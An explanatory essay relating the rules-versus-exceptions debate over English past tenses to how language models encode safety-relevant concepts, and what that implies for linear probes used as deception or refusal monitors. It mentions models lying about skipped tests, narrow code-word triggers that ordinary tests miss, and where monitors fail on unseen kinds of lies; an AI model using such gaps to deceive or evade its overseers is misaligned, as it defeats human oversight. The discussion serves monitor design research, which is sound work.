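# Are safety-relevant concepts encoded like regular rules or like memorised exceptions?

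## The debate over regular and irregular verbs

English verbs form the past tense in two ways. Most add *-ed* (*walk*, *walked*), and speakers can immediately do the same with a verb they have never met. About 180 others, such as *go* (*went*), have past tense forms that speakers must learn verb by verb. Since the 1980s, linguists and psychologists have argued over whether this takes two mental mechanisms, a rule and a memory, or one network of learned associations can produce all the forms. The same question applies to how large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, encode safety-relevant concepts, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request, whether it treats a statement as true, whether it is deceiving its user, and whether a hidden phrase in the prompt has switched on some harmful behaviour.

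Developers can look for safety-relevant concepts such as deception in a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The simplest detector is linear. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum is high enough. A developer trains it on examples, perhaps a few hundred lies and as many honest answers, then uses it on new cases. That is safe only if the model encodes deception with a pattern that extends to new cases, as *-ed* extends to new verbs. If the model encodes each sort of lie in its own way, much as a child has to learn *went* separately from *walked*, a detector can catch every lie in its training set and still miss sorts that it wasn't trained on. Its designer then needs examples of every sort, or another kind of monitor. Nobody in the verb debate was studying refusal or deceit,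 so the debate doesn't show which safety-relevant concepts are encoded in which way. It does offer a set of distinctions and a long record of how evidence on this kind of question can mislead.

### Regular, irregular and quasi-regular forms

The regular past tense ending has three pronunciations, depending on the last sound of the stem (the bare verb). It is a *t* in *sacked*, a *d* in *sagged* and an extra syllable in *patted*. An irregular form is one that this pattern does not predict. The extreme case is *went*, which shares nothing with *go*. Most irregulars are quasi-regular, meaning irregular but partly patterned. For example, *sing* and *ring* become *sang* and *rang*, while *keep*, *sleep* and *weep* become *kept*, *slept* and *wept*. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson sorted 181 English exceptions and found that 177 keep something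 of the regular pattern. Of the 181, 59% end in *d* or *t*, as regular past tenses do (*told*, *sent*, *hit*), and nearly all the rest keep the consonants of the stem and change only a vowel.

Some irregular verbs follow a partial pattern, but the pattern does not make a verb's past tense predictable. Pinker and Prince observed in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that *flow* and *glow* resemble *blow*, *grow* and *throw* as closely as those three resemble one another, but *flow* and *glow* are regular.

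Children supply the best-known evidence that speakers do more than memorise. A child who has been saying *came* correctly may start to say *comed*, or *goed* for *went*, which no adult has taught, before settling on the right forms. Psychologists call this a U-shaped learning curve. In 1958 Jean Berko tested the same ability directly with invented words, in what became known as the wug test. When told that a man is "ricking" and asked what he did yesterday, most people answer "ricked", which they cannot have memorised. But people often give an invented verb an irregular past tense if it sounds enough like irregular verbs such as *sing* and *ring*. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) report in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* that Berko's adult subjects gave *glang* or *glung* as the past tense of *gling* in 75% of responses.

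Two kinds of frequency also matter. Type frequency is the number of different verbs that follow a pattern, and token frequency is how often a given verb is used. The regular pattern has a very high type frequency. Irregular forms survive because of high token frequency. The ten most common English verbs are all irregular, and an irregular verb that falls out of use tends to become regular. Something similar happens in language models over repeated rounds of retraining. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), *wringed* had replaced the rare form *wrung* by the third generation, while *went* lasted until the tenth. By then, irregular forms overall had declined by 42.7%.

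### The 1986 model

Before 1986, most linguists assumed that the ability to inflect new verbs showed the use of a rule. That year, David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a small neural network that inflected new verbs but contained no identifiable rule. It took the sounds of a verb's stem as input and produced the sounds of its past tense.

Their network had a fixed number of on/off units, but words vary in length, so they cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # marking a word's edge, *kill* becomes #ki, kil, il#, and *killed* becomes #ki, kil, ild, ld#. They then broke these into triples of phonetic features, such as a vowel, then a voiceless sound, then a stop. This gave 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weighted connection from every input to every output, 211,600 in all.

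Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, restate the model in modern terms. If *x* is the vector of features for the stem, the predicted features of the past tense are

threshold(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a single matrix of weights, *b* a vector of constants, and the threshold turns each sum into on or off. Training consisted of showing the network a stem and comparing its output with the correct form. When an output unit was off and should have been on, the procedure slightly raised the weights reaching it from the active inputs and made the unit easier to switch on. When a unit was wrongly on, the procedure did the reverse.

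After about 200 passes through 420 verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland's network could produce *looked* from *look*, *hit* from *hit* and even *went* from *go* with one set of weights. During training it made childlike errors such as *bringed*. McClelland and Patterson explain how regular and irregular forms can share the weights. Hundreds of verbs end in a voiceless sound and add a *t*, so the connections from "ends in a voiceless sound" to "add *t*" grow strong. *Keep* uses the same connections, but it also activates features it shares with *sleep* and *creep*, and the connections from those features adjust the vowel. In their account, *kept* is the regular past tense plus a local correction. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child "need not figure out what the rules are".

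### A rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince answered with a book-length critique. Some of their objections were about how the model coded sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), which consist of the same triples, so the model could not tell them apart. The model could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, though no human language forms words by reversing them.

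More fundamental objections concerned the model's input, which contained only sounds. The model therefore had to treat *ring* and *wring* alike, although one becomes *rang* and the other *wrung*. Speakers also say that a batter *flied out* and that an army *ringed* the city. According to Pinker and Prince, these verbs come from nouns, and only verb roots can have irregular past forms, so they take the regular past tense whatever they sound like.

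They objected mainly that the model had no variable. The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" applies to any stem, including one with unfamiliar sounds. The network had only connections from particular sound features to other particular sound features, so it could fail to produce any answer for a verb with unfamiliar features. Rumelhart and McClelland's own test data supported this objection. The network failed on 24 of 72 regular verbs that it had not seen in training, even though it had trained on 336 others nearly 200 times each. For six of the 24, including *jump* and *pump*, no answer rose above the noise. *Mail* came out as *membled* and *squat* as *squakt*, and several verbs got the ending twice, as in *typeded*. Detectors can fail in a similar way, doing well on familiar data and then very badly on a new kind.

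The network's childlike errors could also be explained by the order of its training data. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it mostly on irregular verbs at first and then added many regular ones, and its performance dipped after the change. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the mix of verbs children hear does not change in this way.

They proposed two mechanisms, memory and a rule, in place of the network. To produce a past tense, a speaker searches memory for a stored form. If there is one, such as *went*, it blocks the rule. Otherwise, the rule adds *-ed* by default. Memory in this account also links similar words, which is why speakers occasionally say *brang* for *bring*, and why the irregular verbs that survive tend to be either frequent or members of a rhyming family. But the rule should not depend on a verb's sound, meaning or frequency.

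### The exchange of 2002

That indifference is a strong prediction, and researchers spent much of the next decade testing it. In 2002 the two camps set out their cases in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman argued that the two mechanisms rely on separate brain systems, with irregular forms stored in declarative memory, which holds facts and words, and the rule in procedural memory, which holds skills. McClelland and Patterson argued for one integrated system and examined the predictions on which the two theories differ.

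One part of the debate concerns how children acquire the regular ending. If they learn it as a rule, they should acquire it suddenly. Defenders of the rule pointed to a boy named Adam, whose use of *-ed* where English requires it rose from 0 to 100% within three months. McClelland and Patterson replied that the 100% rested on eight observations, and that the same records showed a gradual rise from 24% to 44% over six months.

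Evidence about sound and meaning was a stronger challenge to the strict version of the rule. More than 300 English verbs end in a voiceless fricative (*rush*, *laugh*), and all of them are regular. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people rate the regular past tense of an invented verb more highly when the verb sounds like a group of real verbs that are reliably regular. Michael Ramscar put the invented verb *frink* in different stories and found that people tended to use *frank* as its past tense when it seemed to mean something like drinking, but shifted towards *frinked* when it suggested blinking.

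The best evidence for two mechanisms seemed to come from patients with brain damage. Ullman and colleagues had described a patient who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones and 5% of those for invented verbs. Other patients, with damage to their knowledge of word meanings, had more trouble with the irregulars. If injury can remove either ability and largely spare the other, the two would seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Patterson, McClelland and others suspected that some patients did worse on regular past tenses because these are harder to pronounce. Regular forms end in more consonants, an average of 2.0 in Ullman's materials against 1.2 for the irregulars. The researchers found ten patients who did better on irregular verbs and retested them on lists matched for complexity of sound. The advantage disappeared, with 26% correct on irregulars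 and 29% on regulars. The patients still read irregulars aloud better on matched lists, which the researchers attributed to irregular forms such as *ground* and *rose* that are also concrete nouns. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

McClelland and Patterson also argued that quasi-regularity counts against the view that memory alone produces the exceptions, because that view does not easily explain why 177 of 181 exceptions look partly regular. A network that passes all verbs through the same weights would use the overlap between regular and irregular verbs, which a rule cannot do once memory has blocked it.

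Seidenberg and Plaut, who had both built networks of this sort and so had a stake in the dispute, reviewed it again twelve years later and judged it unclear who had won. They report that, most commonly, a given factor affects both regular and irregular forms, but unequally. A single network predicts this directly. The two-mechanism theory can account for it if the associative memory also stores regular verbs, but they argue that the rule then explains little. From the network side, McClelland and Patterson accept that a rule-based model with graded rules and word-specific information could become empirically indistinguishable from a network. Two quite different mechanisms can therefore produce much the same behaviour, and nearly all the evidence in the dispute was behavioural, since researchers could not directly inspect the mechanism inside a speaker.

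### Later networks on the same task

Kirov and Cotterell trained a recurrent network to produce English past tenses. This type of network reads and writes words one sound at a time, so it doesn't need the triples and avoids the problems they caused. They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and held out a tenth of the verbs for the final test. The network got 99.9% of the regular verbs right in training and 98.9% of the regular verbs it had never seen. It produced no blends such as *ated*.

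The model got 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training set right but only 28.6% of new ones, which is how item-by-item learning looks from outside. Of the five new irregulars it got right, three were familiar verbs with a prefix, such as *retell*, and a fourth, *sling*, rhymes with *fling* and *cling*. Every error on an irregular verb was a regularisation, such as *throwed*. A rule-learning program by Albright and Hayes got every regular verb in the test right and every irregular verb wrong, including those in its training data.

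The results answered many of the 1988 objections, though not the one about words that sound alike. They did not settle whether there are two mechanisms. Kirov and Cotterell wrote that the network's internal computations were opaque, and that they could not say whether it contained one path or two. A network that inflects verbs accurately could have learned either a rule with a separate store of exceptions or a single blended mapping.

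They also reported that the network's preferences among invented verbs matched people's slightly better than the rule-learning program's did, with correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. But Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same network repeatedly and found that the match varied from run to run. Even after they pooled the runs, the rule-learning program fitted the human data better. Tests in other languages have not supported the claim either. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), a study of Spanish verbs, concludes from earlier work that how models differ from people depends on the language, the class of word and the training.

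Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, gave the task to small transformers, the type of network that underlies current language models. When they trained on the full set of verbs, accuracy was at least 93% on unseen regular verbs and between 0 and 22% on unseen irregular ones. Cutting the number of different regular verbs in each pass from 283 to 48 lowered the basic model's accuracy on new regular verbs from 77% to 59%. Repeating the irregular verbs as often as they occur in real text raised accuracy on new irregulars by less than five percentage points on average. In about 90% of the errors on irregular verbs, the model gave the verb a regular form. One version had to label a verb as regular or irregular before inflecting it. When the experimenters supplied the correct label, its accuracy on unseen irregulars rose from 10% to 54%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in recognising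 that a verb was an exception, and with the label the model could often guess the form from the partial patterns.

Ma and Gao read this as some degree of abstract knowledge of regularity, but still judged the models a poor fit to people. The poor fit hardly matters for a monitor, because its designers can ask how a language model stores things whether or not the model resembles a child. The old division between rules and memorised exceptions is also still used outside the argument about children. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and groups irregular past tenses with vocabulary.

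### Transformers, probes and AUROC

Researchers can study the computations inside a language model, which Kirov and Cotterell did not attempt with their network. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for *it* can take in information from the noun that *it* refers to. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

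Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If *h* is the vector for one token, then in a common design, leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

*h* ← *h* + attention(*h*, earlier tokens)

*h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every token that might come next.

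A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant, and compares the result with a threshold. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far *h* extends along it. Each output unit of the 1986 model had the same form, yet that model also produced irregular forms such as *went*. Each unit had 460 weights with which to fit 420 verbs, enough to fit many exceptions without any general pattern behind them. A probe on a modern model may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred labelled examples, so success on those examples is weak evidence that the concept is regular.

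The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers above lies. AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise many more false alarms than true ones.

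## What "rule" and "exception" could mean inside a network

For verbs, the word "regular" covers several properties that usually go together in speech but need not go together in a network. For a safety-relevant concept, they are better treated as four separate questions:

- Does the behaviour extend to new cases, as *-ed* extends to invented verbs?
- Can a linear probe read the feature from the model's internal vectors?
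- Do many items share the same weights, or does each depend on weights of its own?
- Does a broad condition set off the behaviour, or a narrow one, such as a single phrase?

Researchers can use outputs alone to test whether a behaviour extends to new cases, but to find out whether items share weights, they have to disturb the network and see which items it then handles worse.

### How the answers can differ

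A model can follow a general rule that a linear probe can't detect. Suppose its vectors contain two numbers for each statement it discusses. Let *a* be 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and let *b* be 1 if the model treats the statement as true and 0 if it treats it as false. A lie is any case in which *a* and *b* differ. A linear probe flags a lie when *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* exceeds some threshold *t*. To avoid flagging honest denials, where both numbers are 0, *t* must be at least 0. To flag both kinds of lie, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then their sum also exceeds *t*, so the probe also flags honest assertions, where both numbers are 1. No choice of weights can therefore work unless some layer of the model computes the mismatch and writes it into the residual stream along its own direction.

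A probe may also be able to read something that the network does not extend to new cases. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) trained small transformers on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where *mundi* names a shape. All blickets had the same shape, while their colour and texture varied. Children who learn enough such names come to expect that objects sharing a new name will also share a shape. The models always preferred the right shape to a wrong one for the 32 nouns in their training data, but for new nouns they chose correctly only 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

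That failure may be partly due to the test, since a new object's shape can't be inferred from its name alone. For the familiar nouns, a linear probe would very probably succeed, because the models' vectors had at least 256 entries, enough to fit almost any assignment of shapes to 32 nouns. Yet the stored pairs had little influence on the output of most of the models. In four of the five sets of training runs, the correct shape was never the most probable next word, even for a familiar noun. A probe can therefore read a feature that doesn't generalise and has little effect on the output.

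A behaviour that occurs only under a narrow condition can still share weights with other behaviours. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every request that contains a certain code word. This condition is as narrow as the one for *went*, which appears only as the past tense of *go*. But the model may produce these refusals with the same weights it uses to refuse dangerous requests, and a probe for refusal might then detect both kinds of refusal.

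### The example of *went*

*Went* gives different answers depending on whether the question is about its form or its meaning. A speaker or network has to store the form, but the meaning is partly regular, because *went* places going in the past exactly as *walked* places walking in the past. A model might reflect this by building both vectors from a shared part and a part specific to the verb:

*h*(walked) = *walk* + *past* + other information

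*h*(went) = *go* + *past* + other information

A probe whose weights line up with the *past* direction would give both *walked* and *went* a high score. A detector that predicts the past-tense form by adding *-ed* to each stem would find *walked* but miss *went*, because it would search for *goed*.

There is some evidence that language models separate meaning from form in this way. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own weights. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) studied two sets of heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b, one that copies the meanings of earlier words and one that copies the exact tokens. It used the weights of each set to filter the model's internal vectors. With the meaning filter, *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* was nearest to *Beijing*, and accuracy on such analogies was 80%, against 47%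 for the unfiltered vectors. With the written-form filter, *coding* − *code* + *dance* gave *dancing*. Noun plurals worked with both filters, but pairs such as *search* and *searches* worked only with the written-form filter, perhaps because the *-s* on a verb adds little to its meaning.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, looked for inflectional features such as past tense and plural in 25 models and six languages. In English, linear probes identified these features with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer. To measure how much of this was memorisation, they also gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the identity of the base word, such as *walk* in *walked*. The inflection probes had therefore found something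 that many words share, while the word-identity probes did little better than probes trained on random labels.

Neither study compared regular with irregular words, so neither settles the case of *went*. A probe trained mostly on regular verbs might have learned to recognise the *-ed* ending, and would then miss *went* despite its high average score. Training the probe on regular verbs alone and testing it on irregular ones would test for this.

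Lies could work in the same way. A model may lie on occasions that have nothing in common. It might claim to have run a test that it skipped, and elsewhere give a false reason for refusing a request, each because of particular examples in its training. A monitor that tried to predict these occasions would need a list of them. But the model might enter the same internal state each time it lies, and a probe for that state would then catch lies on unlisted occasions. Studies of word forms can't confirm this hypothesis. Deception probes often fail on new kinds of lie, which suggests either that the models have no such state or that the probes have learned something else. For example, a probe trained on lies that models were told to tell might detect the instruction, much as a probe for the past tense might detect *-ed*.

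### Tokenisation

The comparison with verbs is imperfect because a language model receives only token numbers, whereas a child can hear that *walk* is part of *walked*, and the 1986 network received the sounds of each stem. In the vocabulary of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for study, *go* is token 564 and *goes* is 4566, while *grab* is 10013 and *grabs* is 42562. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) points out that a model has to memorise hundreds of such pairs, much as English speakers memorise *is* and *are*. Less common words can also be split in places unrelated to the ending. *Uphold* is one token, but *upholds* consists of *up* and *holds*. Capital letters add more entries. *Apple* has 11 in GPT-4's vocabulary, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), and a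 model has to learn the spelling again for each.

At the start of training, *walk* and *walked* are as unrelated as *go* and *went*. The model has to learn any connection from how people use the words. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the token vectors of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. In both, training can adjust a token's input vector only when that token occurs in the text. The vectors reflected word meanings and parts of speech after about 15% of training. Many of the words whose vectors changed most after that were rare, often technical, and were moving closer to their own inflected forms.

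A regular pattern can still emerge from vectors that the model learned one at a time. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) took verbs whose base form and past tense are both single tokens, subtracted each base form's vector from its past tense's vector, and averaged the differences. The researchers then added this average to the vector of a base form such as *walk*, gave the sum to Llama-3-8B in place of a token, and had the model name the word. The model produced the right past tense for 71% of about 600 verbs, or 81% when they checked the first ten layers as well. For about 2,900 verbs whose past tense is not a single token, the figures were 9% and 29%. This second group is closer to a wug test because the average did not include those verbs, but it is also harder because the model has to spell out the answer in several tokens.

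The strength of the pattern depends on the vocabulary. Reif and colleagues found that shared offsets worked best in models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabularies, such as Llama 2. Models with about 40,000, such as Gemma 2 9B, tended to represent inflected forms as separate items. The same pair of words can therefore be more regular in one model than in another. The concept of deception is not a vocabulary entry, so this effect does not directly apply to it. But the results show that a model can give items a common direction even when it has to learn each one separately.

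### Grammatical number in Pythia

In a more detailed example, Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how a model chooses between verbs such as *is* and *are* after a phrase like "the men in the park". They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, and looked for features that differed in strength between matched sentences with singular and plural subjects. To test whether a feature mattered, they set it to its value in the other sentence of the pair and measured the effect on the model's preferences across 367 pairs of verb forms.

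The plural features they found were already present in the table of token vectors, before any layer had acted. One covers both irregular plurals, such as *men*, *women* and *people*, and regular ones, such as *makers* and *traders*. Among the features that select the next word, one favours *are* and *have* as well as regular forms such as *describe*, and another favours *is* and *has* as well as *delivers* and *learns*. The plural noun features divide the vocabulary by meaning rather than by regularity. One responds mainly to people and organisations, another to objects such as lamps and trucks, and a third to words connected with art and religion.

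This is good evidence that a model can store word pairs individually and still mark them with shared features. It is not a direct test of regularity, because the evidence for irregular words comes from lists of the tokens each feature marks most strongly. The researchers did not measure whether the features affect irregular words as much as regular ones.

They also found that plural is marked and singular is mostly the default. In sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", setting the strongest plural feature to its singular value removed 64% of the difference in verb preference, while setting it to its plural value in a singular sentence produced only 21% of that difference. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b also had almost exclusively plural features, though in Llama adding the main feature often had more effect than removing it.

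Every type of sentence used the same noun features, but the path from noun to verb varied. Pythia-70m used an extra feature when other words separated the subject from its verb. Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it by hand, but its normal strength did not depend on whether the distant subject was singular or plural. Manipulating a direction can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction.

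### Verb conjugation in GPT-2

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) compared regular and irregular verbs directly, but the comparison is much weaker than it first appears. The study looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, uses to choose *walks* after *Alice* and *walk* after *Alice and Bob*. Africa ranked the model's 144 heads by their effect on this choice and added them one by one to a selected group, while replacing the output of every head outside the group with that head's output on a random prompt.

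For the simplest sentences, 12 heads reached an accuracy of 65%, against 70% for the whole model. For irregular verbs, 97 heads reached 82%, against 93% for the whole model. Africa explains the larger number of heads by saying that irregular forms require memorisation, which involves much more of the network.

However, the study's example of an irregular verb is *eat* and *eats*, which is regular in the present tense. *Eat* is irregular only in the past. The number of heads also rose sharply for changes unrelated to irregularity, reaching 82 when a word such as *Surprisingly* came before the subject and 55 for the past tense. The target was different too, since the group for irregular verbs had to approach 93% rather than 70%, and elsewhere the study puts the full model's accuracy on irregular verbs at only 62%. Finally, Africa examined only attention heads, not the MLPs, where a model may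 well store information about particular words. The result that at least five heads mattered in every setting fits shared machinery, but the count of 97 is not evidence that exceptions need machinery of their own.

### Predictions for a linear monitor

The table covers every combination of answers to the four questions. The predictions are inferences, and they assume that the monitor's designer has labelled the training examples correctly.

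| Does the behaviour extend to new cases? | Can a linear probe read it? | Do items share weights? | What sets it off? | Prediction for a linear monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | Either | It fails even on familiar kinds of case. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad condition | A modest, varied set of examples should be enough, and the monitor should work on new cases. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow condition | It should work once the behaviour starts. Ordinary prompts rarely produce the behaviour, so the designer must find another source of examples. |
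| Yes | Yes | No | Broad condition | It should work for the mechanisms in its training data. It catches others only if they lead to the same internal state, as *walked* and *went* may do for the past. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Narrow condition | It has the same limits, and ordinary tests won't reveal what it misses, because they don't contain the trigger. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Either | Training on some of the learned cases should be enough to catch the rest. |
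| No | Yes | No | Either | It catches the cases in its training data and may miss all the others, so the designer needs a complete list. |

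## How to test whether a feature or relation can be read linearly

A probe can memorise its training examples, so a careless test will make almost anything look linearly readable. The right test depends on whether the probe has to read a feature or a relation. A feature, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement, has a few possible values that many items share. A relation maps each item to its own answer, for example a verb to its past tense or a country to its capital.

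### Features: probes and random labels

Li and Subramani used the following procedure to look for inflection in their 25 models:

1. Run the model on ordinary sentences and save each word's residual stream vector at every layer. If a word takes up several tokens, use the last one.
2. Label each vector with the feature (past, plural and so on) and set some of the vectors aside for testing.
3. Train a linear probe on the rest.
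4. Train a small non-linear probe on the same vectors.
5. Give every distinct word form a random label, so that each occurrence of *walked* might count as "plural" and each occurrence of *houses* as "superlative". Train both kinds of probe again on these labels.
6. Subtract the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones to get the selectivity.

Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which has an exact solution. Let each row of *X* be one training vector, and let the matching row of *Y* have a 1 in the column for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then

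*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

where *I* is the identity matrix and the constant λ keeps the weights small. For a new vector *h*, the probe chooses the class with the highest score in *hW*.

The random labels are a control task, which Li and Subramani took from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can get them right only by recognising individual words. This works on the test data because the same words appear there in other sentences.

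Results from Llama-3.1-8B show why the subtraction matters. On the vectors that enter the first layer, the linear probe identified inflection with 91% accuracy, but this was not strong evidence of a shared feature because the same kind of probe learned the random labels with 87% accuracy. Selectivity was only 0.04. A quarter of the way through the model, accuracy was 97% on inflection and about 45% on random labels, so selectivity was 0.52.

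At the input, a word's vector is nearly the same each time the word occurs, so random labels are easy to learn. Selectivity can't exceed the gap between the accuracy on random labels and 100%, which limits it to 0.13 at the input of this model. The low figure there therefore doesn't mean that the model stores inflection word by word. Low selectivity may just mean that the control task was too easy, though high selectivity is good evidence that many words share a feature.

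Li and Subramani give a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, a range that mostly describes the layers after the input. They call selectivity for word identity close to zero, although their tables show values of up to 0.18 in English and 0.22 in Russian. They also warn that the two tasks differ in difficulty. The English data contain eight classes of inflection but 7,848 base words, many of them rare, which could explain part of the gap in selectivity.

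Another problem with the comparison is that the English data have 11,720 word forms, or about 1.5 per base word, so naming the base word is almost the same task as learning an arbitrary label for each form. Selectivity would be low on such a task even if the vectors identified every word perfectly. In the Chinese data, which have almost exactly one form per base word, the linear probes' selectivity for word identity was within 0.003 of zero. Russian has nearly three forms per base word and the highest selectivity. Turkish doesn't fit this explanation, because it also has about three forms per base word but mostly low selectivity, though its data set is the smallest of the six.

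The non-linear probe is used to check whether the linear one has missed something. If a feature depends on a combination of directions, as in the earlier example of a lie as a mismatch between assertion and belief, the non-linear probe should have clearly higher selectivity. For inflection, its selectivity was usually lower. In the middle of BERT Base, an older Google model, the non-linear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one (98.3% against 97.7%), but its selectivity was 0.42 against 0.56 because the extra flexibility had mostly helped it to memorise words.

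The linear probes identified past-tense words with an average accuracy of 94 to 97%, depending on the model, and many of those words must have been irregular. But a frequent irregular form such as *said* would occur in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could have learned it individually. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test the probes on words that did not appear in training.

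The same precaution applies to a deception probe, where the repeated item is a scenario. If a designer writes twenty variations on a story about insider trading and splits them between training and test data, the probe may learn to recognise the story rather than deception. The designer can check for this by giving each scenario a random label and measuring how well a probe recovers those labels on unseen variations. Reserving whole scenarios for testing is safer still.

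### Relations: a linear approximation of the model

A feature probe needs one set of weights per class, which is impractical when every item has a different answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simple formula could replace most of the model's computation for a relation.

A good model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with *trumpet*. Let *s* be the vector at the last token of the subject, *Miles Davis*, in one of the middle layers, and let *o* be the last-layer vector that the model uses to predict the next word. If the wording of the relation stays the same, the layers in between act as a function *F* that turns *s* into *o*. This function is highly non-linear in general, but it might be close to linear for the subjects of one relation.

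Any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. For example, *s*² equals 9 at *s* = 3 and has a slope of 6 there, so near that point it is roughly 9 + 6(*s* − 3), or 6*s* − 9. At *s* = 3.1 this gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At *s* = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. With vectors, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, *J*. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number in the output changes with the *j*th number in the input. Around one subject's vector *s*₀, the approximation is

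*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Js* + [*F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀]

which is a matrix times *s* plus a constant vector. If an approximation made around a few subjects also works for the others, the model's computation for that relation is close to linear.

Hernandez and colleagues made the approximation as follows:

1. Choose eight subjects at random and put each into the same sentence. Place the other seven, with their answers, in front of it as examples.
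2. For each subject *s*ᵢ, compute the Jacobian *J*ᵢ and the constant *F*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get a matrix *W*, and average the eight constants to get a vector *b*.
4. Multiply *W* by a scaling factor β, which is the same for every relation in a given model.

The result is the linear relational embedding, or LRE:

LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

Transformers rescale their vectors at several points, and the local slopes systematically understate how far the output moves from one subject to another. The scaling factor β corrects this error. The slopes were too small by a factor of about 2.5 for the sports that athletes play and about 4.2 for capital cities. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the researchers chose β = 2.25.

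One of their two measures was faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE gives the same top answer as the full model. They counted only subjects that the full model got right, and compared only the first token of each answer. In GPT-J, average faithfulness across relations was 43% without the scaling factor and 59% with it.

Causality measures whether the map can be used in reverse to control the model. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers took the output vector *o*′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and worked out what change to the subject's vector should produce it:

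Δ*s* = *W*⁺(*o*′ − *o*)

*W*⁺ is an approximate inverse of *W* that keeps only its strongest directions, because a full inverse would amplify noise in the weak ones. The researchers added Δ*s* to the vector for *Miles Davis*, let the model continue, and counted the edit as a success if *guitar* became the model's top answer. This worked 81% of the time on average. Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality, with a correlation of 0.84 when they chose the layer that gave the best causality.

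The causality test is important because a probe can find information that the model ignores. Li and Subramani also edited vectors by adding the average difference between, for example, *-ing* forms and past forms. In most of their models, at least 98% of these edits changed the inflection their probe predicted. They did not check whether the model's output changed, so the result shows little more than that the edits moved the vectors along the probe's direction.

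### Why the test needs new subjects

Faithfulness and causality would mean little if the researchers measured them on the same subjects they had used to build the map. Suppose the vectors for subjects and answers each contain two numbers, and the relation doubles every number. The subjects (1, 0) and (1, 1) then have the answers (2, 0) and (2, 2). A matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) produces both answers, and it correctly predicts (4, 2) for a new subject, (2, 1).

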